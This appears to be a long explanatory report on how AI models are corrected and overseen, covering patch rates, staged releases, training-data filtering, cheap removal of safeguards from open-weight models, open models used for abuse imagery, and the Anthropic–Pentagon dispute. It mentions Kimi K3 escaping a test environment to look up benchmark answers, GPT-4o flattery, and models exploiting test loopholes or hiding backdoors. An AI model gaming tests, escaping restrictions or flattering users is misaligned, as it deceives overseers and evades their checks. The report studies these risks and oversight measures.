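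Measurements of ordinary software show a similar pattern. In April 2014, security researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read private data from the memory of many web servers. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted sites had been vulnerable. Many operators fixed their servers within days, but progress levelled off after about two weeks. Almost two months after the announcement, about 3% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable. Durumeric and colleagues also notified some operators of vulnerable servers, who made repairs at a rate nearly 50% higher than operators who had not yet been notified. Some of the delay was therefore due to operators not knowing about the problem, even though Heartbleed had been in the news around the world.

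Less famous flaws take longer to fix. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch became available to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. About 8% remained open after a year. The 2025 edition examined network devices such as firewalls and the equipment that lets staff connect from home. Organisations fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws in these devices during the year, taking a median of 32 days. That median is close to the half-life in the illustration, but the share left unfixed was more than twice as large.

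These figures suggest that a large minority of owners could keep a faulty model for months, but they are only a rough guide to how owners would treat model weights. Owners might update a model more readily than a firewall, because a new model is often noticeably better. They might also be slower, because a security patch is supposed to leave everything else unchanged, whereas new weights can alter every answer. A hospital that has spent a month testing a model has good reason to hesitate before replacing it. The danger from delay also depends more on how the owner uses the model. A stranger can attack an unpatched firewall at any time, but a model that gives bad advice on skin lesions does no harm if its owner only uses it to translate menus.

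### Software recalls for cars

Cars that receive software over the internet fall between local and central AI, because the driver owns the machine but the manufacturer controls the software. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did not do enough to keep drivers paying attention. Tesla sent the cars new software with more prominent warnings and additional checks on the driver, so owners did not have to visit a garage.

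A manufacturer can reach far more machines this way than the developer of an open-weight model can, and can usually find out which ones have installed the update. US law also requires the manufacturer to remedy a safety defect, and a regulator can ask whether the remedy worked. Tesla could send a fix to 2 million cars much more easily than it could make sure that the fix solved the problem. In April 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into whether the remedy had worked, after crashes involving cars that had received the new software. The regulator noted that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and that a driver could easily reverse it.

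The comparison applies best to devices whose manufacturer still supports them. A cheap security camera may stop receiving updates after a few years, though the model inside keeps running. The owner then has the disadvantages of both arrangements, because the vendor no longer fixes the model and the owner has no practical way to fix it.

### Testing before an irreversible release

A developer that cannot correct a model after release has to find more of its faults beforehand. Tse and colleagues, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, recommend a larger margin of safety for open release. A dangerous ability that a provider could manage by monitoring its own service might be a reason not to publish the weights.

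Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as an attacker might by fine-tuning private copies for biology and for hacking. This was a much better test for an open-weight model than checking whether the published version refused bad requests, because attackers can remove the refusals. An internal safety group concluded that neither copy reached the company's threshold for "High" capability. OpenAI also found that existing open models came close to the fine-tuned copy's biology results on most tests.

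But testing cannot prove that a model is safe, and models have become more likely to exploit loopholes in tests, according to Bengio and colleagues. In August 2026, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a restricted test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. If testing misses a fault, the provider can still correct the model later, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Developers can offer a model as a hosted service before taking the irreversible step of publishing its weights. Casper and colleagues recommend studying such staged releases, which let developers look for unexpected uses and change their plans. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service for twelve days before publishing the weights. GPT-4o's flattery became obvious in three days, so developers could catch some faults even in a period this short, but not a backdoor or an ability that nobody thought to try.

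### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Another approach is to keep a model from learning dangerous things in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights, some of them on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. Their filter first checked each document for terms such as "pathogen". Documents with at least two such terms went to a classifier, which judged whether to exclude them. The first check cleared more than 90% of documents, so filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two of the terms.

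The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tasks but knew much less about the excluded topics. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning, in which each step adjusts the weights on a small batch of examples. The filtering remained effective through up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier protections, which developers added after the main training, usually failed within a few hundred steps.

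A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still use it when somebody supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, the filtered models used it. An owner can also supply such information by connecting a model to a search tool. None of the defences in the study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. The models were small and deliberately undertrained by current standards, and the tests used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

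Results on other models vary. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved its use of several other biology datasets. Casper and colleagues describe this filtering as ineffective. They suspect that the details of the filtering matter, but developers often do not publish how much they removed, so it is hard to tell why some attempts worked and others did not.

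In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression, adjusting the weights at intervals during training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. With a model of 1 billion weights, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the missing ability as with filtering alone.

But resistance to fine-tuning does not prove that the knowledge is missing. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) took the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* and rewrote some of its weights without changing its behaviour. The rewritten model then learned the dangerous material more slowly than a filtered one. The arrangement of the weights can therefore account for some of the resistance. This makes it harder for a developer to know how long a protection will last once attackers can choose their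 own methods.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score

Moonshot used filtering on a much larger model in October 2026. It had noticed that its models got better at hacking with more training, though it had not set out to teach them this. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot traced the ability to security material in two stages of training. The company removed the material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

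Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test gave each model the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, a short hint and three attempts to take control of the program. The uncut version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released version on 81%, so the cuts doubled the failure rate but left the model able to break into most of the programs. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33.3%. Moonshot's new open-weight model was therefore much better at hacking than its predecessor, though not as good as it would have been without the cuts.

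This was consistent with Moonshot's fairly modest stated aim. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as not wanting to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on the same test, so the cuts put Kimi below a competitor it would otherwise have beaten. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, because more organisations can check old software for flaws.

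The UK's AI Security Institute tested the released model on simulated computer networks. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three of them, and was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed the hardest network. Hacking may be especially difficult to filter out, because breaking programs takes much of the same knowledge as understanding how they work. Casper and colleagues draw a similar distinction between removing a whole field of science and removing an ability closely tied to useful ones.

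### Faulty updates and unwanted retirements

A central provider can also spread a fault very quickly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The earlier illustration can be turned around to show the advantage of slow updates. Suppose the new version is the faulty one, and the developer withdraws it after three days. With the same invented figures:

owners who have installed it = 80% × (1 − (1/2)^(3/30)) ≈ 5%

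About 5% of local owners would have the fault, compared with all users of a hosted service that had updated everyone at once. Those owners would also be the most likely to notice a correction, because they install updates promptly.

Automatic updates remove this protection even when the software runs on the customer's own computer. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but many computers that had already crashed could not start normally, and technicians had to repair them one by one. The fault in GPT-4o, by contrast, did not stop OpenAI from replacing the model.

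A provider can also take away a model that people want to keep. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained, some because they had built their work around it and others because they had become attached to its manner. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Some of the users who complained may have liked the agreeableness that OpenAI had tried to reduce. Still, the company made the decision for all users, including those who used the model harmlessly and had no complaint about it.

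Researchers had a similar problem in March 2023, when OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would end access to Codex, a programming model used in about a hundred academic papers. After protests, OpenAI continued to give researchers access, without which they could not have repeated their experiments. People who had built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 could keep using it without asking Runway for an exception, because they already had the weights.

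Providers can reduce both kinds of harm and still be able to correct their models. They can send an update to 1% of users first, give several months' notice before retiring a model, and let customers choose when to move. After the July 2024 crash, CrowdStrike began releasing such updates in stages and gave customers more control over when to accept them. A hospital that waited 30 days before accepting each update would probably have avoided the crash, but it would also have to wait 30 days for a fix for a serious fault.

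## What if the owner is the one who needs watching?

The case for local deployment is based on owners who want the model to behave well, such as a hospital that delays an update to protect its patients. But a fraudster who runs a model at home may supervise it just as closely. He reads every answer, and when the model refuses to write a scam, he alters the model until it does, so his oversight makes things worse for everyone else.

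### Removing a model's safeguards

The owner of a local model can leave out the classifiers that a provider would use, and can cheaply fine-tune away much of the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Sokhansanj describes researchers who, using 2024 technology, removed almost all the safeguards from models with 70 billion weights for less than $200. Another group needed an hour on one consumer graphics card to make a Llama 2 model comply with nearly every unsafe request it had refused. The models seemed to lose little capability.

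Many people who want an unrestricted model can download one that somebody else has already altered. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The original developer cannot see how the altered models are used and, as Tse and colleagues point out, cannot trace a particular misuse to the person responsible.

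Owners can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data. Standard tests often miss the damage, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). The skin clinic that fine-tunes a model on referral letters might make the model more willing to answer dangerous questions without anyone noticing, though this matters little if the model only sorts letters.

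Hosted models have a related weakness when the provider lets customers fine-tune them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment that compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than 20 cents. Gomes argues that restricting open weights therefore leaves the basic vulnerability in place. This is only partly right, because a provider can inspect the examples a customer submits. The altered model also stays on the provider's servers, so the provider can scan its answers and delete the model.

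### An informal comparison from 2025

In May 2025, Sokhansanj sent unsafe requests to several hosted models and to open models running on a MacBook:

| Request | Hosted models | Local models |
|---|---|---|
| Election disinformation | Refused, except Mistral's Le Chat, which wrote it about American elections but not French ones | Mostly complied, sometimes with a warning or a label saying the text was hypothetical |
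| Material on violently overthrowing a government | Refused | Mostly declined, but a version that someone had altered to remove its safeguards gave explicit instructions for attacks |

Sokhansanj did not intend this as a rigorous analysis, and the models are now well out of date. The comparison also can't separate the effect of where a model runs from other differences, since hosted services often add hidden system prompts and filters, and the largest hosted models do not fit on a MacBook. However, the results for the violent request suggest that a developer's training still restrains a local model if its owner does not tamper with it.

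### Abuse images made with open models

The clearest evidence of harm from local models concerns sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds such images online and works to get them removed. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source models "the tool of choice" for offenders who generate this material. These models run offline, accept any prompt and have no meaningful system for detecting abuse. Casper and colleagues also describe modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making such images, though they rely partly on the foundation's earlier work.

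Offenders share these models with each other. The foundation's analysts found 202 such models on one dark-web forum in December 2025, including some that reproduce the likeness of real children whom the analysts knew as victims of abuse.

The foundation also observed offenders advising each other not to use hosted models such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and some forums ban members who try. The offenders fear that a provider will keep the data and that someone will trace it to them. This is unusually direct evidence that central monitoring deters people, because it comes from the people the monitoring is meant to deter. But monitoring has not stopped them from making the images, since they can use local models instead.

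Less cautious offenders do use hosted services. The foundation's analysts have found abuse images on chatbot services on the ordinary web, and the foundation complains that some companies have launched image tools without adequate safeguards. A central provider may therefore need watching too, but the authorities can identify the service and order it to stop.

The foundation found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. It found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, as Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. The headline's 40% compares half a year with a full year, so the monthly rate almost tripled.

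These figures don't reliably measure how much material exists. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that the number of videos depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. It also notes that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025, which probably accounts for some of the increase. The foundation cannot see images that people keep on their own computers or exchange through encrypted networks, so the true total is certainly higher. AI-generated images are still a fairly small share of the abuse images it handles.

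Reports from children do not depend on where analysts search. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, says that a British service for removing such images had received 420 reports from children who believed someone had faked or altered pictures of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. This supports the view that the problem is growing, but the reports do not establish whether the software ran locally or on a website.

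### Cybercrime

There is much less evidence that criminals use local models for hacking and fraud. Sokhansanj warns that misuse of local AI is hard to trace, and that researchers have mostly studied closed models, so conclusions about local ones are extrapolated from that work. In February 2024, for example, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that groups linked to states including Russia and North Korea had tried to use GPT-4 to find security flaws, write code and deceive people. The public knows about this because a provider could see the accounts.

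In August 2025 the security company ESET raised a false alarm when it announced that it had found the first ransomware to use an AI model. Ransomware locks a victim's files and demands payment. The program, which used one of OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models, was a prototype by researchers at New York University. It showed that such an attack was possible, but no criminal had carried one out with it.

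Casper and colleagues cite research that found open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. This doesn't show how many people use such models or whether the models help them. Limited model ability is less of an obstacle with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a criminal would need expensive servers to run it.

Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and that this was not evidence of safety. They are right about capabilities that did not exist then. But the absence of a catastrophe is still some evidence of safety, because people would notice an epidemic or a long power cut even if they couldn't trace it to a model. A lack of reports about fraud with local models is very weak evidence, because a victim of a well-written scam email usually can't tell what wrote it.

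### What a local model adds

Supporters of open models reply that critics should look at marginal risk, which is the harm a model adds to what people could already do without it:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the model − expected harm if it does not

The second term is rarely zero. Without the new model, a fraudster could still write his own emails, use an older model, or ask a hosted chatbot for help with an innocent-looking dating profile.

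The reply is fairly convincing for propaganda. Sokhansanj cites an experiment in which articles by GPT-3, a hosted model from 2020, were as persuasive as real foreign propaganda. After adopting GPT-3, a Russian-backed outlet published 2.4 times as many articles a day, and they were no less persuasive. The outlet did this with a hosted model, so a local one would mainly have spared it the risk of losing its account.

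Abuse images are different because, before image generators, making a new photographic one generally meant abusing a child or altering an existing picture by hand. A hosted model may refuse, or its provider may identify the user. A local model without safeguards therefore makes new images much easier for offenders to get, and the forum bans suggest that they know this.

However, the baseline changes with every release. Suppose that ten models come out in succession, and each makes an attacker 10% more effective than the one before:

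total increase = 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times

Each developer could truthfully say its model made the attacker only 10% more effective, yet the attacker would be 2.6 times as effective as at the start. Marginal risk is a sensible way to judge a single release, but someone also has to track the total risk.

The calculation should include benefits to defenders, such as those Moonshot described. Tse and colleagues add that open models make security teams less dependent on a few closed providers. They cite the second *International AI Safety Report*, which says the benefits of open weights may outweigh the additional risk. Defenders can also use a hacking model, but an image model trained on pictures of abuse has no legitimate use, so the answer probably differs between the two.

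### Whether restriction moves misuse out of sight

Another reply is that restricting open models would push users to places where they are harder to monitor. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, compares three policies. If governments restrict access without offering an alternative, Gomes expects users to turn to unofficial copies, offshore providers and smuggled chips. If they restrict access but subsidise a monitored cloud service, more users stay where someone can audit them, although people who want to avoid oversight still leave. Gomes prefers the third policy, which keeps the weights open and relies on safeguards in the chips to check how people use the models.

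Banning an open model can reduce its use and still increase hidden use. Suppose 1,000 companies run an open model on rented servers, where the hosting company knows who they are, and the government then bans the model. Perhaps 800 companies switch to a provider's closed model, 50 give up, and 150 keep a copy and run it in their own offices. The open model now has 85% fewer users, but the number no outsider can see has risen from zero to 150.

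Gomes gives two main pieces of evidence that people evade restrictions. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's AI chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The research company Gartner surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders in 2025, and 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools that their organisation had banned.

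Neither piece of evidence directly supports the claim about open weights. The smuggling case shows that chips can get past a ban, but not that anyone could audit the buyers before. The employees in Gartner's survey were using public tools, many of which are hosted services such as ChatGPT. Their employers could see less, but the provider could see more than if the employees had run a model on their own laptops. An article in Tech Policy Press makes a similar argument, that broader export controls would make it harder to see where models go, but this is also a prediction.

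The argument is strongest for companies, universities and governments, which would otherwise use open models publicly. It is weak for the offenders on the dark-web forums, who already run their models offline. A restriction could hardly make them harder to observe, and it might make it harder for newcomers to join them, at least with models not yet released.

### Searching personal computers

The remaining reply is that the only way to watch local models is to watch people's computers, which would be worse than the harm it is meant to prevent. Sokhansanj argues that the authorities would have to monitor the computer itself to tell whether someone is using a model to analyse private data or make harmful fake images, and considers such monitoring impractical and a violation of fundamental rights.

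If the government made every home computer scan for illegal use of AI, and the software wrongly flagged one computer in a thousand, 50,000 innocent owners would come under suspicion in a country with 50 million computers. When a provider's classifier makes a mistake, an employee reads a conversation, but to clear the owner of a computer, the police might have to look through family photographs, medical letters and years of email.

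Universal scanning would also be bad at catching the people it targets. An owner who can remove a model's safeguards can probably remove the scanner too, or use an old computer that never had one. People who avoid Grok for fear of being traced would try this, so most of the people still being scanned would have nothing to hide.

But this is an argument against watching everyone's computer all the time, and narrower measures exist. The police can search one suspect's computer with a warrant. Websites can compare uploaded pictures with a list of hashes, short codes calculated from known abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* reports that Britain's communications regulator has extended the requirement to do this to more sites, including pornography services. Hash matching doesn't search private files, but it can't detect a newly generated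 image until an analyst has found the image and added its hash to the list. This is a serious weakness against software that can make a new picture in seconds.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse Imagery in E2EE Environments* argues for checking pictures as people upload them to encrypted services, and maintains that this can protect privacy. Such a check is much narrower than scanning a whole computer, but it would apply to everyone who sends a picture, and a government could later extend it to other kinds of picture. It would also detect only what people share, so it would miss an offender who kept the images at home.

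### Repositories, rented servers and chips

Since no provider watches a local model, outsiders have to intervene elsewhere. One place is a model repository such as Hugging Face, which hosted more than two million models by 2025, according to Gomes. It can delete a model and suspend its uploader. Sokhansanj describes a model fine-tuned on a notoriously hateful section of the website 4chan. Hugging Face soon removed the model, saying only that it broke the repository's terms, but people could still download it elsewhere, as they could with Stable Diffusion 1.5. A repository can make a harmful model harder for casual users to find, but it can't stop people from sharing the model on a dark-web forum.

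Companies that rent out servers have more influence over the largest models, which few people can run at home. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the businesses that provide access to a model are often in the best position to act. A hosting company can close a customer's account, but it would have to read private data to find out how the customer uses the model. It could do more about obvious neglect. About a third of the open Ollama servers in the SentinelLABS survey were on the largest cloud companies' networks, so those companies could have warned the customers. None of these measures apply to the image generators and smaller language models that run on an ordinary gaming computer.

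Governments can also control chips, and export rules already limit who can buy the most powerful ones. Gomes wants new chips to provide attestation, a signed statement of which software they are running, and proposes limiting how much computing anyone can do without it. This could reveal a large secret project but, as Gomes acknowledges, it would not affect chips people already own. A small model needs so little computing that a limit low enough to stop it would also stop video games. If manufacturers built the system into home computers, it would raise much the same privacy problem as scanning them.

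### Tracing, export rules and prosecution

Investigators can sometimes trace a modified model to its source. The Internet Watch Foundation notes that a model file may contain the names or captions of its training pictures, and that a generated image may carry a record of the software that made it. People can delete this information, and Tse and colleagues explain that they can also disable any watermark the developer built into the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend more research on tracing, mainly to learn how open models spread and what people do with them. Even perfect tracing would identify only the model, and thousands of people may have the same file.

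Export rules can be very effective against hosted models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere.

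The order was a crude measure, since it also cut off every American customer, but one letter to one company made two models unavailable worldwide. A letter could not make published weights unavailable in the same way. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they are applied at the right points, which for the weights themselves means before publication. An article in Just Security points out that a developer that had to check who was downloading its model would no longer be offering open access. The check would also do little about domestic misuse.

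American officials nevertheless suggested in the summer of 2026 that they might restrict Chinese open models, according to an August article in Tech Policy Press. The article argues against a ban but says developers of open models should have the same duty as others to reduce foreseeable risks. A licence requirement for publishing weights could also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech.

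The law can also punish the user, wherever the model runs. Britain bans AI-generated abuse images, and by October 2026 it had also banned adapting or sharing models to make them. Developing such a model can lead to up to five years in prison, according to InternetUA. When the Internet Watch Foundation compared laws in March, the EU was still negotiating a similar offence, and no US federal law explicitly banned the models. A US district court had also ruled that the constitution may protect the purely private possession of AI-generated abuse images, though not their production.

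Prosecution can hold an owner accountable even if nobody was overseeing what the owner did. The offender's computer may contain the model, the prompts and the pictures, which could give the police better evidence than a provider that had deleted its logs. But the police first need a reason to search it. People who sell abuse images have to advertise, and some members of the public who see the adverts report them to the foundation. Someone who makes the images alone and shows them to nobody is much less likely to attract attention.

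## Who should have the last word when provider and customer disagree?

Laws against abuse images forbid some uses of a model no matter who runs it. When provider and customer disagree about a use that no law clearly forbids, the technical arrangement may determine who gets their way. A provider that runs the model can refuse a request, while the owner of an open-weight model can ignore its developer's wishes. In 2026 the US military had arrangements with two providers that divided control differently, and its dispute with one of them reached two courts.

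### Two arrangements with the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Department of Defense used a special version, Claude Gov, through Anthropic's partner companies. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the lawsuits that followed, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down after delivery. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

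Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. In an April court filing, Anthropic said it could not manipulate Claude inside classified military networks, Newsday reported. According to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*, the company also said it had no visibility into the model's use there.

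OpenAI kept more control in the deal for classified work it reached on 27 February, described in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Its models run only in the cloud, never on edge devices, and OpenAI operates the classifiers and other safety software around them. OpenAI says this lets it verify for itself that the military stays within the agreed limits.

| | OpenAI's agreement | Anthropic's Claude Gov |
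|---|---|---|
| Safety software | OpenAI runs and updates it | A monitor records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see |
| Provider's view of use | Enough to verify the limits, according to OpenAI | None of the prompts |
| Provider's staff | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearance assist the government | Anthropic responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests |
| Ways to stop a forbidden use | Classifiers, or ending the contract | The contract, or withholding later versions |
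| Written limits | "All lawful purposes", with restrictions tied to existing law and policy | No lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans |

The Pentagon also got access to Claude through cloud companies, so who runs the software around the model matters more than where the servers are.

OpenAI's approach should enforce some limits better than others. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a model on a distant server, so keeping models off edge devices rules out one kind of autonomous weapon. OpenAI's broader claim that fully autonomous weapons would require edge deployment is probably too strong, because a drone with a working link could take instructions from a model in the cloud.

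Surveillance is harder to detect. Suppose an analyst asks a model to match two lists of names and addresses. The request looks much the same whether the lists contain foreign spies or American protesters, and its legality may depend on a warrant that the classifier has no access to. OpenAI's cleared staff could ask about the warrant, but only if something led them to look at the request.

The contract's wording also leaves room for disagreement. It bars the military from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or the department's policy requires human control. The department writes its own policy, though OpenAI says the contract holds the department to the policies in force at signing. On 2 March the two sides added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using personal data bought from companies.

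### How the dispute began

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude for a new deployment. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. He was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or an essential supplier.

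Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. OpenAI reached its own agreement the same day.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He feared that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions. Michael later said he was referring to a December meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. This objection was reasonable, because a commander can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone during a missile attack. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations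 beyond its two restrictions.

The Pentagon seems to have cared more about who decides which uses are acceptable than about whether a company might interrupt an operation. A fear of interruption should have made it more worried about OpenAI, which can update the classifiers around its model, than about Anthropic, which could not touch a model it had delivered. But OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording and Anthropic did not. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a risk, Michael was still trying to agree on wording with the company and told its chief executive, Dario Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

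### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, and each led to a separate case (Anthropic, 2026, front matter). The California case concerned a law about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government backed away from its claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it.

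The case in Washington concerned a broader law from 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law's definition of this risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a detailed account of the opinions.

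The majority accepted the Pentagon's concern that it could lose a model at a critical moment. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

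Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside verbs such as "sabotage", so she thought the word covered only deliberately subversive or deceptive acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label, which would let the government punish a supplier for negotiating.

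The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Her ruling also blocked the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic, but the label under the 2018 law remains in place.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive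 in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

### Control through the next version

Anthropic argued in its defence that a model does not change after delivery. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is a fair point about closed models in general, because a customer that cannot train the model itself has to return to the provider for improvements, and the new version may include changes the customer did not want.

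A model can also fail a customer without anyone interrupting it. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic and its partners then worked to give the agency a suitable version. There is no sign of bad intent, but the agency could not fix the problem alone.

The Pentagon has some protection because it and its cloud suppliers test every new Claude model before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision, and could keep the old one if the new one failed. These tests could easily catch a model that refuses ordinary military requests, but they would be much less likely to catch a backdoor, because hidden triggers are hard to find in any model. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical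 Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Models from OpenAI and Google are also black boxes that could contain hidden backdoors, so this risk cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on different grounds. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer, who also filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

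Refusing future sales is less dangerous than cutting off a model in use. A customer with six months' notice can find another supplier, but people may die if a supplier cuts off a model during an operation. Anthropic could refuse to sell the Pentagon the next version, but on the evidence in the California case, it could not interrupt the Pentagon's use of a model it already had. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon could therefore have ended the relationship in an orderly way without calling the company a security risk.

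An open-weight model would have removed the provider from the decision. The Pentagon could have run the model on its own servers and fine-tuned away any unwanted refusals, and no company could have known how it used the model or objected to that use. The Pentagon would have given up some capability, since the best American open-weight model was about six months behind the best hosted ones in December 2026.

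### What the public cannot see

Much of the dispute concerned an incident that remains unclear. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company had raised concerns with the software firm Palantir about the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, on 3 January. The record in the California case does not show whether the executive was asking about law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Before the blacklisting, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

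Anthropic could not see the prompts, so it must have learned about Claude's role from a person or a news report. Oversight under its arrangement therefore depended on someone disclosing how Claude was used. A contractor's employee who noticed a forbidden use might have had to choose between keeping a military secret and reporting a breach of contract.

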